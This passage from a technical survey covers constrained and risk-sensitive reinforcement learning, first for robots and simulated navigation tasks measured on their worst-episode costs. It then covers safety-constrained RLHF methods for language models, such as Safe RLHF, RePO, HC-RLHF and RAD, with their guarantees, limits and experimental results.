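Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, then ran them on the real machines without further training. They found that assigning a single cost to each unsafe episode tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They therefore used a smoothed cost at each step and relied on the conversion from step costs to an episode probability.

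In the walking task, the robot had to keep its body at least 0.67 meters high, limit its tilt and stay balanced over its feet. RSGF had far fewer violations than PPO, which ignored the constraint, and eventually earned about as much reward. It also met height limits for squatting and crawling that PPO violated. In the squatting task, RSGF was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO while earning a similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

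The drone had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved toward it. RSGF kept the violation rate low throughout training and earned a return similar to PPO's. PPO had safety penalties this time but still sacrificed safety for return, and larger penalties made its training unstable. The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

The proposition does not explain these results. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments ran fewer episodes than the proposition requires and did not meet its step-size condition. They have no tight bounds on the biases from their learned cost estimates and other standard shortcuts. In the crawling task, they gradually lowered the height limit during training, but the proposition applies only to updates made under the same constraint. They describe the guarantees as loose compared with the safety they observed.

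### From an episode budget to single actions

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, enforces a budget after training with a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The basic threshold for an action's cost is

remaining budget / remaining steps

The shield substitutes a safer action if the proposed action's cost is above a threshold, which is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps, the first action may cost at most 0.1. If the agent has used 2 after 50 steps, the next may cost up to 0.16. The shield lowers this threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

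Since no action can use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, the total stays within the budget in every episode. This requires accurate costs and a fallback action below the threshold in every state, and some environments can't meet these requirements. The rule can be stricter than the budget requires, because it blocks a single early action with a cost of 1 even if the rest of the episode would have zero cost.

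In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles rather than whether it crashed, so even perfect compliance with the budget would not have ruled out collisions.

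## What trained agents do when their worst episodes are measured

For neural network policies, the theorems on average cost and tail cost are usually too loose to predict behavior, or they require conditions that training does not meet. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how bad a trained agent's worst episodes are. Until recently, researchers seldom measured this because the standard tests report average cost.

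### The standard tests

Many experiments use OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) or its successor. In its simulated tasks, a robot moves around a cluttered area to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. The layout changes every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route. The dangers include hazard zones on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. Tasks are named after their robot, job and difficulty level. In PointGoal1, a simple robot called Point must reach a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones. PointGoal2 has more hazard zones and also penalizes touching vases.

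In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used episodes of 1,000 steps, where each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1 by default. They set a budget of 25 per episode, so a robot could be unsafe for 2.5% of the steps on average. Their tests limited average cost, though they mentioned CVaR and chance constraints as alternatives. They recommended comparing algorithms by the final policy's average return and average cost, and by the average cost per step over all of training.

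Ray and colleagues' results reversed the 2017 finding that CPO kept to its limits better than Lagrangian methods did. Over 18 tasks, CPO's excess over the cost limit was 59% as large as that of PPO, which ignored cost. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO had an excess only 2–3% as large as PPO's, but they earned less than half of CPO's return. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors and inferred that the new tasks were harder. They had also left out the cost shaping that gave CPO a safety margin in 2017.

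CPO did better in later tests. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks on newer software and added others, such as running with a speed limit. On PointGoal1, CPO's average cost was 1.1 times the cost limit in the paper's implementation and about twice the limit in two older ones. Across 20 navigation tasks, the paper's versions of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each met the cost limit on eight, and PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14. Some of the 2019 gap may therefore have come from the code rather than the method. These results are also averages, so they do not show how the algorithms behaved in their worst episodes.

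### The worst tenth of navigation episodes

In October 2026, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming published *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, which measures trained agents' worst episodes directly. They trained five standard algorithms that limit average cost, ran each final policy for 100 new episodes, and averaged the ten highest episode costs to estimate CVaR at α = 0.1. They call a policy tail-safe if this estimate is at most 25, which is also the budget for average cost. In the table, SAC-Lagrangian is soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier on average cost.

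| Task | Method | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
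| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The CVaR ranges from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal1, CPO has a much lower mean cost than SAC-Lagrangian, at 19, but a worse tail. The worst tenth of its episodes contributes 13.9 of that 19, and the rest average less than 6, compared with about 40 for SAC-Lagrangian's ordinary episodes. A developer who saw only the mean costs would prefer CPO, even though its bad episodes have higher costs and it hardly does the task.

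CPO is also the only method in the table with a mean cost within the budget, so the other methods' tails show that training failed to enforce the constraint, not that the constraint is too weak. CPO's 19 is an average over three runs, so one of them could have been above 25.

On another task, PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, and a method that penalizes tail cost had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204. CVaR at α = 0.1 can be at most ten times the mean. Both policies are at or near that maximum, allowing for rounding, so almost all of their cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Both earned a return of about zero.

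### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, in 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) uses a network that predicts the worst violation still to come. In one version, the agent pursues reward only where the network considers safety achievable, and elsewhere it reduces the predicted violation.
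- Budget as state (4 runs) adds the remaining budget to the agent's state, as Sauté RL does.
- A tail-driven multiplier (12 runs) raises or lowers λ according to the CVaR of the last ten training episodes, or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A tail-cost critic (9 runs) predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action. The policy pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

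None of these methods kept the CVaR of cost within the budget. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the return toward zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the return stayed near zero at every setting and the CVaR was between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier λ, only those with λ close to zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far above the budget.

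Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalizing them also discourages the task, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause. Their results do not show that a safe tail is impossible, since a robot in PointGoal1 that stayed still outside the hazard zones would incur no cost and earn about as little as these agents did. The agents gave up their reward without becoming safe, which points to a failure of training. The evidence is limited, because the 38 runs covered each setting only once and only 16 of the constrained policies went through the full test after training.

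### Running under a speed limit

In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to run forward, and each step above a speed limit incurs a cost of 1. The tasks are named HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d after the shape of the body. Tetteh and Fleming adapted ORAC, the optimistic tail-aware method, into OQ-SAC for these tasks and four navigation tasks. Its policy is penalized for the worst quarter of predicted costs, with λ fixed at a value chosen for each task.

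| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses only average cost, was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task, even the tasks where its average CVaR was below 25.

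OQ-SAC's penalty on tail cost was not necessary for tail safety on HalfCheetah and Hopper. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on average cost, every run on both tasks was still tail-safe. On Hopper, this version had a higher return (1,246) and a lower CVaR (0.5) than the original, although returns varied widely between runs. Every run was also safe when they removed the optimistic exploration instead.

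All these versions kept the same hand-picked λ, which may explain their success. On HalfCheetah, λ was 25 and the agent earned a reward of about 2.9 per step, so the penalty for one step above the speed limit cancelled the reward from eight or nine steps. With a penalty that large, an agent that can run well below the limit has little reason to exceed it, and if it never does, it has no tail of bad episodes. A fixed penalty can therefore work well when the task doesn't require harm.

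Lowering the budget for average cost was sometimes enough to meet a CVaR limit too. Tetteh and Fleming trained the two Lagrangian methods once per setting, with budgets of 25, 10 and 5, and tested the policies against a CVaR limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian met this limit on HalfCheetah with a budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5. PPO-Lagrangian met it on Hopper, but not on HalfCheetah at any of the three budgets. Average budgets of 5 and 10 guarantee only that CVaR is at most 50 and 100, respectively, so the successful policies did better than their constraint required.

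Optimizing CVaR did not ensure a safe tail either. Worst-case soft actor-critic, which penalizes an estimate of CVaR, had measured CVaRs of 180 on Hopper and 34 on Walker2d. It was tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was −683. In the four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC's CVaR was between 204 and 468 and its return never exceeded 5. Its training objective penalized the worst quarter of costs predicted from the current state onward, while the test measured the worst tenth of whole episodes.

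### Frequent safe episodes with high return

Tetteh and Fleming propose that an agent can control how bad its worst episodes are without losing return when safe, high-return episodes are common. They ran selected OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, at least 99.5% of episodes were within the budget, and those episodes had a median return over 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

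They describe this pattern as an association, and some of it follows from the definitions. If the ten most costly of 100 episodes average at most 25, then at least 91 episodes are within the budget. A tail-safe policy with a high average return will therefore have many safe episodes with high return. The pattern would be more useful if a developer could use it early in training, or on a policy that is still unsafe, to predict whether stricter training will work, but the experiments do not test this.

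They varied the number of hazard zones in PointGoal1 to see whether crowding causes the problem, with one training run for each number and λ fixed at 0.06.

| Hazard zones | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The tail gets worse as hazards are added, except in the run with two zones. No setting was tail-safe, so the experiment did not find a point at which control becomes possible. The run with two zones shows that an agent can be safe in most episodes without being tail-safe. Six of its 100 episodes were over the budget, and for the CVaR to reach 116, those six must have had an average cost of at least 177.

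Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison between navigation and locomotion. The tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in none of the navigation tasks. The two groups also differ in their dangers, rewards and the randomness of their layouts, so the results cannot separate the effect of cost structure from that of task type. Most results also come from three training runs, and each run's CVaR is an average of only ten episodes.

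### Navigation with longer training

Tetteh and Fleming also trained for only a million steps, while Ray and colleagues had used ten million for the same kinds of robot. Two other experiments with longer training suggest that the worst episodes in navigation tasks are easier to control than the 2026 results imply.

McCarthy and colleagues trained agents on a modified PointGoal1 for five million steps, with ten runs per method. Episodes lasted 400 steps and the budget was 10, which again allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. The worst quarter of SAC-Lagrangian's episodes had an average cost of 31.0. Worst-case soft actor-critic and ORAC reduced this to roughly the budget, while return fell only from 35.1 to 32.1 and 32.8, respectively. If the worst quarter of episodes average 10, the worst tenth can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. The lowest tail cost that Tetteh and Fleming measured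 on PointGoal1 with standard algorithms was 4.4 times the budget. The length of training may not be the only reason for the difference, because McCarthy and colleagues also used a coarser simulation to speed up training.

SteinGate, the method that switches between increasing reward and reducing cost, was trained for ten million steps with the usual cost budget of 25. Chemingui and colleagues report that it kept 99.8% of late-training episodes within the budget on CarGoal1, compared with 25.7% for CPO. Its average return in those episodes was 12.7, compared with 22.9 for CPO. SteinGate therefore easily exceeded the 91 safe episodes per hundred that a tail-safe policy needs, but it was tail-safe only if the remaining episodes did not cost too much. On PointGoal1, 1.3% of episodes were over the budget, and if these cost 500 on average, they alone would bring the CVaR to 65.

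### Other measurements of the tail

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven methods on five navigation and locomotion tasks, with five runs for each combination. Of the 175 final policies, 18 had a mean cost within the budget but a tail cost above it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern. Each policy ran for only 20 episodes, so the "worst 5%" was a single episode. The cost was also artificial, combining a small penalty for forceful actions with a large one whenever the robot's combined sensor readings passed a threshold.

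Tail-aware methods also had mixed results here. On the Goal task, a version of PPO that gives extra weight to the worst episodes had a tail cost of 0.05 per step and a return of 17, compared with 1.7 and 25 for CPO. On Ant, worst-case soft actor-critic had by far the highest tail cost of the seven methods and a negative return. Hou and colleagues used their own reproduction of that algorithm, so the result may not reflect the original's performance.

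A larger sample comes from the survival game Craftax, where an agent gathers resources and can earn points by killing harmless animals. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained one agent with a budget of one killing per episode. This agent observed its running totals and lost nearly all credit for its game score if it exceeded the budget. They compared it with a Lagrangian agent limited to an average of 0.5 killings and an agent that received a fixed penalty for each killing, testing each on about 2,400 episodes.

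| Training objective | Return | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with the fixed penalty also killed almost twice as often on average as the other two, which partly explains its larger tail. The other two are easier to compare because their returns and average numbers of killings are nearly the same. The per-episode budget reduced the number of episodes with more than one killing by about two-thirds while lowering return only slightly.

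The Lagrangian agent did only slightly worse in its worst episodes, even though an average limit of 0.5 killings per episode would have allowed five killings in one episode out of ten. Singh and colleagues found that raising the per-episode budget from one killing to two or four did not increase the return. An agent therefore had little to gain from killing more than once, so a limit on the average was nearly enough to keep its worst episodes mild.

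## Constraints on harm in training language models

Developers also use constraints to train language models. The agent's behavior is the text it generates, and a second model has to score how harmful that text is.

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model fine-tuned on example answers, called the reference policy. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one usually scores higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers. The algorithm also penalizes KL divergence from the reference policy, which gives the model less opportunity to exploit flaws in the reward model. Each prompt is a starting state, and each response is an episode whose reward comes at the end.

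### Safe RLHF

A single score for an answer has to trade helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgments. Annotators marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgments and 67% of the safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

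The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a separate cost model. The safety labels set the cost model's zero point, because training pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

Dai and colleagues first stated a strict goal: the cost of every response to every prompt should be at most zero. This is an almost-sure constraint, and they considered it too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They replaced it with a limit on the average over prompts and responses,

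E[C] ≤ d

and solved the resulting problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Training alternates between updating the language model with PPO and updating λ according to a moving average of the measured cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same procedure for models that process images as well as text.

In the 2023 experiments, three rounds of this training reduced the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful from 53.1% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.5%. Before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values favored one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved helpfulness and harmlessness less than the adjustable λ did.

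### How mild answers offset harmful ones

The low rate of harmful responses is an experimental result, and the limit on average cost does not guarantee it. Markov's inequality limits how often a policy with a low average cost can do great harm, but only if cost is never negative. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. A model could meet an average cost limit of 0 by scoring −10 on 99% of its responses and 990 on the other 1%.

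Some restriction remains if scores have a floor. If no response can score below −B, adding B to every score makes them all nonnegative, and Markov's inequality gives

Pr(C ≥ b) ≤ (d + B)/(b + B)

If the lowest possible cost is −20, almost half of all responses could still have a positive cost under a budget of −10, and almost all of them could under a budget of 0.

The average is taken over prompts as well as answers, so harmless answers to routine questions can offset harmful answers to dangerous ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, prevents it by replacing the cost C with max(0, C) and requiring the average of the new cost to be at most zero. A nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is almost surely zero, so this constraint restores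 the strict goal that Dai and colleagues had relaxed.

No policy can have a cost strictly below a budget of zero, so the usual conditions for a finite optimal λ do not hold. In RePO, λ rises whenever a batch contains a harmful response and never falls. The implementation caps λ, so an optimal policy may still produce some harmful responses if the reward is high enough, as with Sauté RL's finite penalty.

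The table shows the results on a test set, with the cost model as judge. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Unsafe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.2 | 56% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9% | −0.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 4% | +1.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.5 | 58% | – |
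| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23% | −1.2 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.4 | 9% | +0.2 |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B has an average cost well below the limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its responses are unsafe. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO have similar average costs, but RePO has less than half as many unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues also started training from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Constraining the average cost did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

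RePO's objective is also related to CVaR, because setting the threshold w to 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that CVaR is at most the average of max(0, C) divided by α. If the average of max(0, C) is 0.5, the worst 10% of responses (α = 0.1) have an average cost of at most 5. The average of C alone does not give such a bound.

### A final test with the option to return no model

Safe RLHF relies on estimates made during training, so the finished model may not meet even the limit on average cost. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a separate test. Their method, HC-RLHF, works as follows:

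1. The developer sets some prompts aside for the test.
2. On the remaining prompts, the algorithm maximizes reward under a pessimistic constraint: the measured average cost plus K standard deviations must be at most d. K depends on the size of the training batch and of the test set. It is several times larger than an ordinary statistical margin, because checking many versions of a model on the same data tends to make the chosen one look too safe.
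3. The trained model answers the n test prompts. The algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost, m + ts/√n, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs and t comes from Student's t distribution.
4. If the bound is at most d, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

Theorem 4.2 of the paper guarantees that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds d is at most η. The algorithm can return such a model only if the test's upper bound falls below the true average, and a valid bound does so with probability at most η. The proof relies only on this test. The pessimistic constraint is meant to make the trained model more likely to pass it.

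The theorem assumes that the average test cost is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples unless harm is very rare. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. If costs have known bounds, Hoeffding's inequality can replace the normality assumption.

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, including runs that return no model, so it does not mean that a returned model is safe with probability 1 − η. If training always produced models that exceed the limit, then at η = 0.1 at most one run in ten would return a model, but every returned model would be unsafe.

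The guarantee also covers only the average cost. Suppose 98% of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and the other 2% have a cost of 100, for an average of −7.8. With 4,000 test responses and η = 0.1, the test adds a margin of only about 0.3, so the model would almost certainly pass with a budget of 0. More test data would make the developer more certain of the average but would not reduce the share of very harmful responses.

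Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with a budget of 0 and η = 0.1. None of the returned models exceeded the limit on a large held-out data set. If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 successes would be about 4%, so this result fits the guarantee. But each run resampled its 1,000 training prompts from existing data, so the runs were not fully independent. Every trained model also passed the test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting an unsafe one.

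Chittepu and colleagues then trained Llama3.2-3B once with each of five budgets: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF had an advantage because it aims below the stated budget, and Safe RLHF might have met the same limits if given slightly lower budgets. They acknowledge that they cannot establish a failure rate from one trial per budget.

The extra caution did not make the model less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

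### Comparing whole distributions of cost

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the trained model's costs and those of the reference policy. The method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of responses do not exceed. One cost distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its Q is at least as high at every q. Because lower costs are better, the reference policy's distribution should dominate the trained model's. The trained model is then no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost, and its mean cost, CVaR and other spectral risk measures are no higher.

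Often neither distribution dominates. A model may be safer in ordinary responses and worse in extreme ones. RAD therefore measures the total improvement,

G = ∫ w(q) max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq

and requires G ≥ κ. The weights w(q) determine which responses matter most. Uniform weights count all of them equally. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the weight is 10 for the worst tenth of responses and zero for the rest.

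The algorithm samples responses, sorts their costs and compares them with the reference policy's costs at the same quantiles. It calculates G by solving an optimal transport problem, which means finding the way to turn one distribution into another with the lowest transport cost. Adding a small entropy term makes the result smooth enough for gradient-based training.

### What the dominance constraint leaves open

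G counts only the quantiles at which the new model is better. Let H be the corresponding total for the quantiles at which it is worse:

H = ∫ w(q) max(0, Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q)) dq

A spectral measure ρ is a weighted average of quantiles, so the change in it is the difference between the two totals:

ρ(new) = ρ(ref) − G + H

Corollary 3 of the RAD paper follows directly. If G ≥ κ, then

ρ(new) ≤ ρ(ref) − κ + H

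The corollary guarantees the full reduction of κ only if H = 0, which means the new model is no worse at any quantile with positive weight. The training constraint does not limit H.

Suppose the worst tenth of the reference policy's responses each have a cost of 20. In the new model, half of that tenth have a cost of 0 and the other half have a cost of 120. With CVaR weights, G is 10, so the new model satisfies the constraint for κ = 10. But H is 50, and the CVaR has risen from 20 to 60.

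Chittepu and colleagues write that H typically approaches zero as training converges. The reduction in risk depends on this happening, so a developer would have to measure H to confirm it. Limiting G − H instead is equivalent to limiting the spectral measure directly, and would guarantee the reduction whatever the value of H.

Even when H is zero, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy. In the RAD experiments, only 55% of that policy's responses were safe, so a model could improve on it at every quantile and still often produce harmful responses.

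### Results for RAD

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10. The reference policy's average cost was about zero, so these settings required the same reduction in average cost. The linear, power, exponential and Wang weightings give gradually more weight to higher costs.

In the table, a positive advantage means that RAD had a lower cost than Safe RLHF. The scale of the weighted measure differs between rows. HarmBench is a collection of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of the two models' answers to each prompt was less harmful.

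| RAD weighting | Responses judged safe | Advantage in average cost | Advantage in weighted measure | HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | +7.9 | +7.9 | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 | −3.0 | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 97% | −12.5 | +56.6 | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 | −0.5 | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Power | 96% | −3.5 | +9.5 | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
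| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 | +22.2 | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
| Wang | 96% | +5.7 | +27.9 | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

With Safe RLHF, 93% of responses were safe. Uniform weighting gave 92%, which is unsurprising because it targets the same reduction in average cost. Comparing whole distributions was therefore not enough to improve safety. The gains came with weightings that emphasize high costs.

CVaR weighting had the highest share of safe responses, 97%, although its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. Safe RLHF's unsafe responses, 7% of its total, were all in the worst tenth of the distribution, the only part that CVaR weighting considers. The RAD model's ordinary answers had a smaller safety margin than Safe RLHF's, but it gave fewer harmful answers. According to the reward model, it was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, as were the VaR and linear versions, while the other four were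 about as helpful.

The share of safe responses was measured with the same cost model that guided the training, so HarmBench is a more independent check. On HarmBench, CVaR weighting won 3.7 percentage points more often than it lost against Safe RLHF, which is less than the variation between training runs. The power and exponential weightings had clearer leads of about 10 and 8 points, while uniform weighting lost slightly more often than it won. The constraint may not explain all of these differences, because the Safe RLHF runs trained an additional critic network and the RAD runs used a simpler policy-gradient method without one.

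### A fixed penalty that stops at the budget

Several other methods keep the limit on average cost but enforce it differently. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

J(π) − λ max(0, E[C] − d)

with a fixed λ. Unlike a Lagrangian, this objective gives no credit for an average cost below the budget. In the safe/reckless example, any λ above 0.1 makes the optimal policy choose the reckless action in exactly 10% of episodes. A Lagrangian penalty with the same λ would make the agent always choose the safe action. The developer therefore does not have to find the exact price of harm, as long as the penalty is high enough.

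Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the optimal policy's average cost by d + ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. The best feasible policy incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty, λ × violation, cannot exceed the extra reward it gets over the feasible one. If rewards are never negative, the extra reward is at most R, so the violation is at most R/λ. If rewards can be as low as −R, the extra reward can reach 2R and λ has to be twice as large.

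The theorem applies to the exact optimum, which neural network training may not reach. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R. They state that their objective enforces safety in expectation, not for each response, so "certifiable" refers to average safety across responses.

Their cost model makes that average more informative because it is a classifier that scores responses from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Safe answers therefore cannot have negative costs, and Markov's inequality applies again. With a budget of 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more. But a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one can both score close to 1, so the average gives little information about severity.

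Jailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the new cost model classified 14 of the new method's responses as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Human judges found the new method's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455. The new method changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons do not separate the effects of the two changes.

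### Training directly on preferences

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. The method in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) needs only two models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The approach uses a formula for the best policy when a KL penalty of strength β keeps it close to the reference policy. For a given weight λ on cost, this policy multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by exp((r − λc)/β), where r and c are the response's reward and cost, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A model trained only for helpfulness follows the same formula with λ = 0, so the more the constrained model lowers a response's probability relative to the helpful model, the higher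 the response's implied cost. The algorithm first trains the helpful model, then adjusts the constrained model until these implied costs match people's harmlessness rankings, and updates λ between rounds.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on the lost reward and on how far average harm exceeds its limit. These bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the possible responses. A second version removes this dependence by collecting new preferences during training and seeking out responses that the data do not cover. Neither version limits the harm of individual responses.

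### Choosing among answers without retraining

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and select among its answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which calculates λ from a small set of prompts and then scores each candidate answer as r − λc. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest score.

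Finding λ is easier here than in the safe/reckless example because the KL penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with λ instead of jumping. The policy's average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the λ at which the average cost equals the budget.

Theorem 3 of the paper bounds the error in λ, with high probability over the calibration data. The bound is loose because one of its terms grows exponentially as β shrinks. Keeping that term below 0.1 would require about 240 million sampled answers per prompt when rewards and costs are between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β = 1.

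Chittepu and colleagues say that λ has an exact expected-cost interpretation for methods that choose among complete answers. But best-of-N sampling does not exactly reproduce the policy for which they calculate λ. If two answers are equally likely and N = 2, best-of-N picks the better one 75% of the time, however large its advantage, while under their policy its probability depends on the size of the advantage. For methods that adjust the choice of each word as the model writes, they describe λ as a heuristic.

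In tests with best-of-N sampling, the calculated λ kept the average cost within the budget. Smaller values let the cost exceed the budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA with best-of-N had the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. *MultiRisk* (2025) also works with scores after training, and used 500 examples to set thresholds that kept two measures of harm and one of uncertainty within their budgets.

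### Tail limits for responses and for agents

Two papers from September 2026 use criteria other than average safety. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains a model on CVaR because very safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average. The model receives the risk level α as an input with the prompt, so a user can ask for more caution without retraining it. *Beyond Average Safety* applies chance constraints to fine-tuning.

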